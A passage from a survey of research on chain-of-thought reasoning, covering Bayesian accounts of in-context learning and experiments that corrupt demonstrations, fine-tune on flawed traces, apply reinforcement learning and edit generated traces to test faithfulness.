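*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gave the idea a mathematical form the year before chain-of-thought prompting appeared. The paper assumes that each document in a model's training data has a hidden "concept" that governs how the text continues. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most likely completion of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

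For a finite list of possible tasks, their central equation becomes:

p(output | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The last factor is the probability of a particular task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the task was in training multiplied by how probable the prompt would be for that task. Examples help by concentrating this probability on one task. The second-to-last factor describes what the model would write for a given task, which depends largely on training.

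An incorrect example can still help a model identify the intended task if it is more probable under that task than under the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is choosing between three tasks: writing worked solutions, giving only answers, and writing deliberately wrong sums. Every demonstration shows written steps with an error such as 32 + 42 = 75. Such an error appears in one in ten worked solutions. Texts that give only answers show written steps one time in 10,000. Texts with deliberately wrong sums always contain an error, but they are extremely rare.

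| Task | Before any demonstration | Chance of one such demonstration | After 1 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem in written steps | 20% | 1 in 10 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 0.2% |
| Give only the answer | Just under 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Write steps with wrong sums | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 99.8% |

For one demonstration, the first task gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, the second about 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008, and the third 0.000001. Dividing each by their total gives the percentages. A demonstration with this error is unlikely as a worked solution, but far less likely as an example of a bare answer. The model therefore treats the task as solving problems in steps, and it will usually add correctly because most sums in its training data were right.

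After eight demonstrations, the third task is the best explanation, because eight errors in a row are unlikely to be accidents. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the invented numbers, but the pattern resembles what Yang and colleagues observed on GSM8K, where invalid traces did serious harm only when there were many of them. The calculation may also explain why labelling a mistake makes it safer to include. A careful teacher might well include a false sum labelled "wrong explanation", so the labelled sum doesn't suggest that the task is to add badly.

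This calculation uses only the form of the theory. Xie and colleagues assumed that examples are drawn correctly from the intended concept, so their theorem does not cover flawed ones. They also assumed that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text perfectly, that this text comes from a hidden Markov model (a simple type of random process), and that the output is a single token with no steps before it. Under these assumptions, they proved that predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows. This holds if each example provides more evidence for the right concept over every rival than the model loses through unnatural jumps between examples, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples make this easier because they contain more evidence. If the same is true of reasoning, a long trace could be a better clue to the task than a bare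 answer, even when part of the trace is wrong.

The theory implies that a model can learn little that is new from a prompt. When Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts, the models failed on prompts that used five other concepts. GPT-3.5's large improvement on base-9 addition looks more like learning. But base 9 may appear somewhere in the training data, and the demonstrations may have made a rare task more probable. This explanation is hard to rule out because nobody can list the tasks a large model knows, so the theory is difficult to test on real models.

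Real models also may not update as the theory requires. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from the same year that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, this means that a learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it generates more data from them. Bayesian inference may still be a useful approximation of what models do with a prompt.

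### Errors in some of the steps

Two later theories deal with demonstrations with intermediate steps. In *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer model with a single attention mechanism, trained on artificial tasks in which each step turns one pattern into another. They proved that this model can solve a new task perfectly from partly wrong demonstrations. The main requirement is that at every step the correct continuation is more common across the demonstrations than any particular wrong one. The model attends to the same step in demonstrations that have reached the same point as its own solution, then chooses the most common continuation.

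Their example has two patterns, A and B. Starting from A, the correct trace stays at A and then moves to B. Of the demonstrations that start at A, 60% get the first step right, and 60% of those also get the second right. The others wrongly move to B at the first step, and 80% of them then return to A, which is the correct move from B. Altogether, 56% of the demonstrations end at A, the wrong answer. A model that saw only the answers would give A. A model that follows the most common continuation at each step stays at A and then moves to B, the correct answer.

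The number of demonstrations needed is proportional to 1/(α × τ × ρ)². Here α is the share of demonstrations that begin from the same pattern as the new question, τ is the lowest chance, across starting patterns, that a demonstration is correct throughout, and ρ measures the correct step's lead over the closest alternative. Halving any one of these quadruples the number needed.

This could explain why scattered errors do little harm, and it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models can combine steps from different demonstrations. It does not explain Wang and colleagues' result. Their demonstrations all had invalid plans, so text-davinci-002 had no correct majority to follow, and the model in the theory has no other knowledge of the new task. The task-recognition explanation relies on prior knowledge of how to solve word problems, which the theory leaves out.

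Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, compared errors in different parts of a demonstration. Each trace has an input x, an intermediate value z that is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and a final value y that equals z plus some noise. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in real language models. They concluded that adding random noise to the demonstrated final values makes almost no difference when there are many demonstrations, while adding it to the intermediate values increases the error.

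The ranking does not carry over reliably to language models. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, swapping answers between demonstrations hurt performance far more than swapping whole traces. Random noise with an average of zero tends to cancel out over many examples, but an answer that contradicts its own trace does not, and a language model can detect the contradiction.

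Cui and colleagues also added labelled mistakes to the demonstrations given to real models. Explaining each mistake seemed to matter. On a task that tracks objects as people swap them, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.5% with correct traces alone, 57.6% with labelled mistakes added, and 61.2% with explanations of those mistakes as well. The model may have learned from the mistakes here, since the explanations showed which steps to watch.

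### Taking the demonstrations away

If demonstrations mainly identify the task, an instruction that identifies it equally well should be able to replace them. Cheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. Any difference in accuracy therefore came from the demonstrations, not from the instruction to reason.

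The demonstrations seemed at first to help on GSM8K, but the scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer. In one output that Cheng and colleagues print, the model correctly boxed 6, but the software took 12 as its answer. Demonstrations hid this fault because they ended with a phrase such as "So the answer is" and the boxed number, and models that copied this ending put their answer last. When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the boxed number, accuracy without demonstrations rose above accuracy with them. They corrected only the scores without demonstrations in that first comparison, but later experiments with all the scores corrected led to the same conclusion.

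To check whether the demonstrations were badly chosen, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of selecting eight demonstrations, including at random, by similarity to the test question and by the complexity of their reasoning. Most of the stronger models did as well or better without any demonstrations. Where demonstrations did better, the margin was often tiny, such as 0.2 percentage points on GSM8K. Traces written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than ordinary ones and occasionally beat the prompt without demonstrations, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six Qwen2.5-Max traces on MATH.

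They then damaged the demonstrations given to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters:

| Condition | What happened to the demonstrated answers |
|---|---|
| Half replaced | "XXX" took the place of a random 50% of the tokens |
| Shuffled | All the words were in random order |
| All replaced | "XXX" took the place of every word |

The questions and the instruction to reason remained intact. Accuracy barely fell in most settings, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced.

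Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models largely ignore demonstrations. They also cite Qwen2.5-7B's low attention to the demonstrations in its prompt. Their error analysis suggests a weaker conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B made almost the same number of mistakes on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but only 91 of the mistakes were on the same questions. Adding the demonstrations corrected 92 other mistakes and introduced 91 new ones, so it changed the outcome on 183 of 1,319 questions. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the model always chose its most probable next token. The model was therefore not ignoring the demonstrations entirely, but this does not show that it used their reasoning, since small changes of wording can also alter a model's answers.

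Even with the corrected scoring, some weaker and older models benefited from demonstrations, including Llama-3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and the original Qwen-7B. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them, although both are much smaller than LLaMA2-7B, so size alone does not explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so much worked reasoning in training that they no longer need examples in the prompt.

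If removing a demonstration would not lower accuracy, finding that a corrupted version works just as well does not show which parts of the trace matter. Experimenters first need to establish that intact demonstrations beat a plain instruction to reason, using software that recognises the answer in either format. The smaller this advantage is, the less an ablation can show about which parts of a trace are useful. The advantage was about eight points for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, roughly zero for the Qwen2.5 models, and 39 points for GPT-3.5 on base-9 addition.

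Damage that lowers accuracy below the level without demonstrations is still informative, but about how a prompt can lead a model astray.

### Tasks on which demonstrations still help

The results for mathematics do not extend to every task. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on ProverQA, a set of logic problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Eight demonstrations with written reasoning improved all twelve models on the easy and medium problems and nine on the hard ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hard problems. The last column shows accuracy after Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the demonstrated questions and reordered the premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged.

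| Model | No demonstrations | Eight clean demonstrations | Eight with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

Qwen2.5-72B thus gained 16 points from demonstrations on logic, although it had gained little or nothing on mathematics. Some of this improvement may again come from format. The models had to return their reasoning and answer in a structured format, which demonstrations make clearer. When the scoring software could not read a response, it could fall back on the first letter that looked like an answer option. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the distractions left it intact but removed 38% of Qwen2.5-14B's improvement and 23% of Qwen2.5-72B's. The distractions may also have lowered scores themselves, so these percentages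 don't cleanly measure how much the models learned from the original questions.

Longer prompts are another way to test for learning. If demonstrations only identify the task, adding a hundred to the first few should not help much. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 demonstrations with written reasoning in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. With more demonstrations, non-reasoning models gained little or became unstable, and Llama 3.3 70B could get worse. Reasoning models generally improved. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the geometry problems in MATH from 66.2% to 73.1% and shortened its reasoning by 24%.

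Chung and colleagues then checked whether the improvement came from the demonstrated reasoning. They kept every question and final answer but replaced all the traces with the one from the first demonstration. If the improvement came only from the format or from the questions and answers, the model should have done just as well.

| Geometry accuracy | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
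| Qwen3-8B, matching traces | 57.62% | 67.01% |
| Qwen3-8B, one trace repeated | 57.62% | 65.76% |
| Qwen3-14B, matching traces | 66.17% | 73.07% |
| Qwen3-14B, one trace repeated | 67.01% | 70.56% |

With 16 demonstrations, the repeated trace did no harm. With 128, it lowered the two models' accuracy by 1.3 and 2.5 points, which Chung and colleagues take as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures from the traces. The evidence is weaker than that, because the drops amount to six and twelve of the test's 479 questions. With the repeated trace, Qwen3-8B still kept 87% of its improvement from the additional demonstrations, and Qwen3-14B kept 51%. Most of the smaller model's gain must therefore have come from something other than traces that match their questions, perhaps from seeing more geometry questions with their answers.

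Other results in the same study show that models respond to their demonstrations, but not that they learn new methods from them. GPT-5.2's geometry accuracy rose from 76.0% to 81.2% when the same 16 demonstrations were reordered so that their subject changed gradually. A model that ignored its demonstrations would not be so sensitive to their order. But the small models of Xie and colleagues were also sensitive to order, with differences of 10 to 40 points, even though they could only select among concepts they had learned in training.

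Chung and colleagues found that demonstrations with questions similar to the test question worked best for a classification task, but that similar demonstrations did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones for mathematics and questions about detective novels. Their explanation is that two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, and the model tries to use the method it has just seen. If so, models take methods from demonstrations, though here it made their results worse.

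Demonstrations can also be more useful when they are wrong. Chung and colleagues had models write their own traces and kept only those with wrong final answers. They compared these with the correct traces supplied with the geometry problems, averaging over five orderings:

| Model | Demonstrations | Correct traces from the dataset | The model's own wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% |
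| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90 | 57.4% | 59.5% |

Chung and colleagues argue that a model learns best from reasoning it can easily follow, and that its own reasoning is the easiest. But the dataset's traces may instead have lowered accuracy by leading the models to write in an unfamiliar style, and the models' own traces may simply have avoided this. The study's tables don't include accuracy without demonstrations, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. If Llama-3.1-8B could reach 36% with no examples, its own wrong traces would not have helped it, and the dataset's correct traces would have lowered its accuracy.

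### Correct demonstrations that mislead

Even correct demonstrations can fail to identify the right task. Qiu and colleagues showed this by having a model label film reviews as positive or negative. They edited the reviews in the demonstrations to change their sentiment, for example by turning "I can say" that a film is wonderful into "I can't say" that it is, and changed the labels so that they were still correct. The table gives accuracy in percent with 32 demonstrations, first on ordinary reviews and then on reviews edited in the same way.

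| Model and test reviews | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Edited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary reviews | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, edited reviews | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary reviews | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, edited reviews | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |

Edited demonstrations nearly halved Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews, which it could label almost perfectly without demonstrations. Every demonstration came with the instruction to judge sentiment, so the model probably understood the general task. The more likely problem is that the demonstrations fit more than one rule. A model could label "I can't say this film is wonderful" as negative by judging the sentence's meaning or by reversing the sentiment of its most obvious word. Ordinary demonstrations are ambiguous too, because they fit both judging the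 meaning and following the most obvious word. That would explain why they lowered even Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on edited reviews from 79.1% to 37.3%.

In Xie and colleagues' theory, examples are guaranteed to select the right concept only if they distinguish it from every other concept. The edited reviews do not distinguish well between two rules, even though they are correct. A worked problem with a false sum still clearly shows that the answer should include written steps. Qiu and colleagues propose a broader version, in which a prompt also provides evidence about what kind of input to expect, which features matter and how to treat distractions.

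Larger models were usually less prone to this kind of confusion, though not always. On a set of complex math word problems, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the demonstrated questions, such as the weight of some marbles that the solver only has to count. The reasoning and answers in the demonstrations were all correct, but with 16 demonstrations, the added numbers reduced LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%. The 13-billion-parameter version scored about 56% with or without them.

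## Experiments that train models on corrupted reasoning

A flawed demonstration in a prompt may do no harm simply because the model doesn't use it. Researchers can rule this out by training the model on flawed traces instead. They usually use supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model already trained on ordinary text and adjusts its parameters to make it more likely to write each successive word of a set of worked solutions. The model then answers new questions without any worked examples in the prompt, so the traces can affect its answers only through what it learned from them.

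These experiments need much the same controls as the prompting experiments. The model before fine-tuning corresponds to a prompt without demonstrations, and a model fine-tuned on questions and answers alone corresponds to standard prompting.

### Wrong digits and disordered steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on traces written by reasoning models, which often stop to check a result or try another approach. The chat model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7% after it was trained on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1.

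For their ablations, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct maths traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, corrupted them in several ways, and fine-tuned the original chat model separately on each version. The next table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems: MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. The baseline for the retained gain is the chat model's average before fine-tuning. The table uses 54.2%, the mean of that model's four scores, although the paper reports the average as 56.7%.

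| Content of the training traces | Accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 73% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% | 83% |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0% | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | -424% |
| Keywords such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% | 72% |

They also used a language model to split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. These edits left the written-up solution at the end of each trace intact. Retained gains are in brackets.

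| Steps affected | A third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% (67%) | 57.2% (25%) | 56.1% (16%) |
| Deleted | 62.3% (67%) | 53.5% (-5%) | 49.5% (-38%) |
| Replaced | 63.7% (78%) | 52.0% (-18%) | 44.5% (-79%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure across steps matters far more than the content of any one step. The models' outputs help explain why. After training on fully shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on traces with replaced steps, it wrote about a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". It had learned to write plausible individual steps that did not build on each other. Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking for prompts, where incoherent traces hurt performance more than invalid ones.

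The content results are less clear-cut than the conclusion suggests. Wrong final answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, more than a quarter of the 12 points that intact traces had added. Most of that drop comes from three AIME questions, and Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so the true drop could be close to zero or considerably larger than 3.2 points. Structural damage that put only a third of the steps out of place lowered the score about as much as most of the content damage did.

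Random digits caused by far the largest drop in the study, but only when they replaced every digit, so content clearly matters when the corruption is complete. This may be because partial corruption leaves a usable signal. With 70% of digits replaced at random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% restored by chance), compared with 7% for each alternative. With all digits replaced, every digit is equally likely. Li, Lu and colleagues' theory of prompting similarly requires the correct step to be more common than any particular wrong one. Another possibility is that the corruption also randomised the final answers, so the model learned to give random answers.

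Li and colleagues softened their claims when they published the study in November 2025 as *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They dropped the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" and left the result for fully random digits out of the main text. They added that their conclusions might not apply to training on much larger sets of traces.

Fine-tuning can make a capable model worse even when the solutions are orderly. The same researchers fine-tuned the model on short solutions from a standard maths dataset, and its average fell to 43.8%, slightly lower than after training on traces with every step taken from other problems. This may be because short solutions teach the model to write less before answering. A score below the starting point therefore does not by itself show that incoherence did the damage. The shuffled traces are better evidence of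 that, since models trained on them still wrote long responses but lost most of the gain.

Deleting steps at random may also exaggerate how many a model needs. *EPiC* (2025) describes a method that cuts the middle of a trace but keeps the beginning, where the solver works out what the problem asks, and the end, where it settles on a solution. Models trained on these shortened traces did about as well as models trained on full ones. Removing individual words throughout a trace hurt performance more than removing whole steps at random. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that when compression is strong, shortening the wording of each step does less harm than merging steps.

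### Wrong answers are not the same as wrong reasoning

A larger study, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about wrong answers. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, then sorted the traces into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. They fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on one set or the other. On five maths benchmarks, models trained on the incorrect set reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on the correct set, and 94.7% of their accuracy gain. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every test question, so these figures are less affected by sampling noise than those of Li and colleagues.

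The models had not simply memorised the wrong solutions. On the training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.6% after training on incorrect traces, 21.5 points higher than before training and close to the 36.4% it scored after training on correct ones. Incorrect traces also helped when correct ones were scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when five times as many incorrect traces were added. Yu and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into a long, step-by-step solution.

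However, a trace with a wrong answer can contain mostly good reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined ten traces with wrong answers from Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these counted the same choices of university courses more than once but happened to arrive at the right total. Sorting traces by final answer therefore only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

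To test reasoning that was bad throughout, Chandra and colleagues prompted the same model to write traces with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on mixes of these and correct-answer traces in different proportions.

| Training traces | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 23% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 19% |
| Solutions written by people | 17% |
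| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed traces grew, and a model trained only on flawed traces scored below the 12% it had reached before fine-tuning. Traces with ordinary wrong answers lowered accuracy much less, probably because the sound steps in them were still useful.

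The table also shows that models trained on model-written traces with wrong answers slightly outperform those trained on correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns more easily from text in a style close to its own. Training on human solutions paraphrased by Gemma-2-27B-IT, instead of the originals, raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. The 9B model reached 34% with correct model-written traces. Comparing wrong model-written traces with correct human solutions therefore varies style as well as correctness, and style alone can change accuracy by several percentage points.

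### Correct paths after invalid searches

All these models had learned a good deal of mathematics before fine-tuning, and nobody could check their long traces automatically. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided both problems by training models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used the architecture of a small Qwen model, with about 380 million parameters.

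The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored and gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to cell n, and h(n) estimates the number still needed as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. The algorithm keeps a list of cells to explore. At each step it explores the one with the lowest score and adds its open neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. The trace contains a "create" entry for each cell added to the list and a "close" entry for each cell explored. A checking program replays these entries and rejects the trace if, for instance, it adds a wall or explores a cell when another on the list has a lower score.

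Stechly and colleagues trained one model on 50,000 mazes with correct traces and paths, and another on the paths alone. For a third, they exchanged the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a record of a search through a different maze. All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The test mazes came from this and four other methods, with 1,000 of each:

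| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 35.1% | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 35.0% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 21.8% | 30.8% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves with loops) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 26.0% |
| Searchformer (randomly placed walls) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The model trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. This happened for about 5% of its correct paths on Wilson mazes and 18% on depth-first mazes. On drunkard's-walk mazes, it found only 25 correct paths, 24 of them after an invalid trace. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it did at least as well on every kind of maze.

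The advantage of swapped traces appeared in more than one training run. In a later version of the study, Stechly and colleagues trained models on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of this kind, the model trained on correct traces scored 56.2% and the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%. When they repeated the training from different random starting parameters, the scores were 64.9% and 86.8%.

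A search through the wrong maze may help because it gives the model extra computation, although rows of dots, which also add computation, had not helped LaMDA. Stechly and colleagues suggest that the model learns to write text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

Models trained on correct traces may have done worse than those trained on swapped ones for two reasons. One is that a model trained on correct traces learns to rely on its search, so a mistake there can spoil the path. A model trained on swapped traces would not learn to rely on them, because they carry no information about the current maze. The other is that correct traces may lead a model to write for too long. Stechly and colleagues tested a model trained on Wilson mazes on 100 grids with no maze to solve. It succeeded on only five, and its traces often exceeded the 32,000-token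 limit. Both explanations are conjectures, but they would account for the large gap on unfamiliar mazes without implying that useful reasoning never matters.

The benefit of swapped traces largely disappeared in a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. Stechly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on Wilson mazes, with the searches written out in English:

| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
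|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 1.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 1.3% | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 14.5% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

They suggest that their findings can generalise to such models, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above its level before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone did slightly better than training on swapped traces on three of the five kinds of maze, and much better on a fourth. Swapped traces added almost nothing over that baseline, while correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes. The result from the small models therefore doesn't show that larger language models don't need meaningful traces.

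### Swapped and scrambled traces in word problems

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, found a clearer limit in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem is to calculate the total number of manatee organs in a salt marsh, given how many manatees live there and how many organs each one has. The generator records which quantities depend on which others, so a program can check whether each step uses the right ones.

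The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and the table gives their accuracy on problems up to that length and on longer ones. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because all the arithmetic is modulo 23.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
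| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The 81.7% accuracy with swapped traces depends on short problems, so it supports the maze result less than it seems to. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, about 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. It could probably solve the short ones without written steps, so an irrelevant trace did little harm. On problems longer than those in training, where swapped traces had helped most with mazes, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always answered zero.

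Light shuffling did not measurably hurt performance, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. This is partly because the checker is strict and rejects lightly shuffled traces even though they still contain most of the information needed to solve the problem. Heavier shuffling hurt performance far more on long problems than on short ones, which suggests that the models relied on the content of their traces when the problems were hard.

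Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid reasoning either. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the clean model's correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of these traces had proper syntax and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, a mistake readers could easily miss. The model had learned only from valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything. Puduppully and colleagues nonetheless caution that an invalid trace does not rule out useful computation inside the model. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), written by some of the maze study's researchers, goes further and argues against reading such text as thinking at all.

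### Reinforcement learning after flawed imitation

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate existing traces. Reasoning models usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate their own traces. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Puduppully and colleagues point out that DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and proper format but not for sound steps. Reinforcement learning could remove flaws learned by imitation if they lead to wrong answers.

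Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K reasoning traces with realistic mistakes inserted, such as a wrong operation or a forgotten step. Each mistake was carried through the later calculations. They varied the type and position of the mistake, the share of corrupted traces and whether the final answer was correct, producing 360 corrupted training sets that they compared with an intact one. In their main scores, a question counts as solved if either of two attempts is right.

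After imitation alone, models trained on intact traces reached 43.61% accuracy, while those trained entirely on corrupted traces averaged 13.80%. Correct traces with wrong final answers did the most harm, much as swapping only the answers had done in prompts. Reinforcement learning on the original problems then raised accuracy to about 60%, regardless of which traces the model had first imitated. The model trained on the worst corrupted set finished only 1.83 points below the one trained on intact traces.

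Some imitation still helped. The model reached 35.00% with reinforcement learning alone, and 69.30% when it first imitated eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues infer that the model learns the form of a solution from imitation and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. Eight examples with true sums led to only 60.93%. False sums are unlikely to be better for a model than true ones, so differences of this size may come from chance. But nearly all the other small sets of simple sums, true or false, also led to better results than any of the full GSM8K training sets.

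Formatting probably explains part of this benefit. The scoring program accepted an answer only after a particular marker, and the model trained without any imitation wrote poorly formatted traces. With 32 attempts per question instead of two, this model solved 80.1% of the questions, so it could produce a correct, properly marked answer to most of them, but not reliably.

The study's title says that reinforcement learning "unlearns" corrupted reasoning, but the accuracy figures cover only final answers. In the maze experiments, where a program could check the traces too, Stechly and colleagues saw accuracy and validity move apart. They applied reinforcement learning to models that had learned from 50,000 Wilson mazes with some of the traces swapped:

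| Share of traces swapped | Correct paths, before and after | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% to 82.5% | 84.9% to 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8% to 87.9% | 81.2% to 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% to 91.2% | 30.3% to 13.2% |

All three models became much better at finding paths, but only the one trained on the fewest swapped traces also produced valid search traces more often. Rewarding correct answers seems to have reinforced whatever behavior already led to them, including writing a search through the wrong maze. Large reasoning models start with far more knowledge and train on a much wider range of problems, so they may not develop in the same way. This is hard to check because no program can verify their long natural-language traces step by step, as the A* checker does for the maze models.

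## Experiments that edit the reasoning the model writes

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a trace, without verifying the trace, by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes. This is more direct than damaging a demonstration, because a model can still write a good trace after a bad demonstration, as text-davinci-002 did after invalid demonstrations. When the researcher edits the generated trace, the question and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so a systematic change in the answers must come from the edit.

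### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out the procedure that most later experiments follow. They had a 175-billion-parameter chat model write 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The traces averaged four sentences. They then altered each trace in one of four ways and asked the model for the answer again.

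| Edit | What Lanham and colleagues did | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Deleted everything after a given sentence and asked for the answer | Whether the later sentences affect the answer |
| Mistake | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there | Whether the model uses what it has written |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the beginning and let the model continue | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
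| Filler | Replaced the whole trace with repeated dots | Whether extra computation is enough |

In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In its trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not an answer option, and chose 4.67%.

The next table gives results for five of the eight tests. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where the cut or mistake could fall.

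| Test | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
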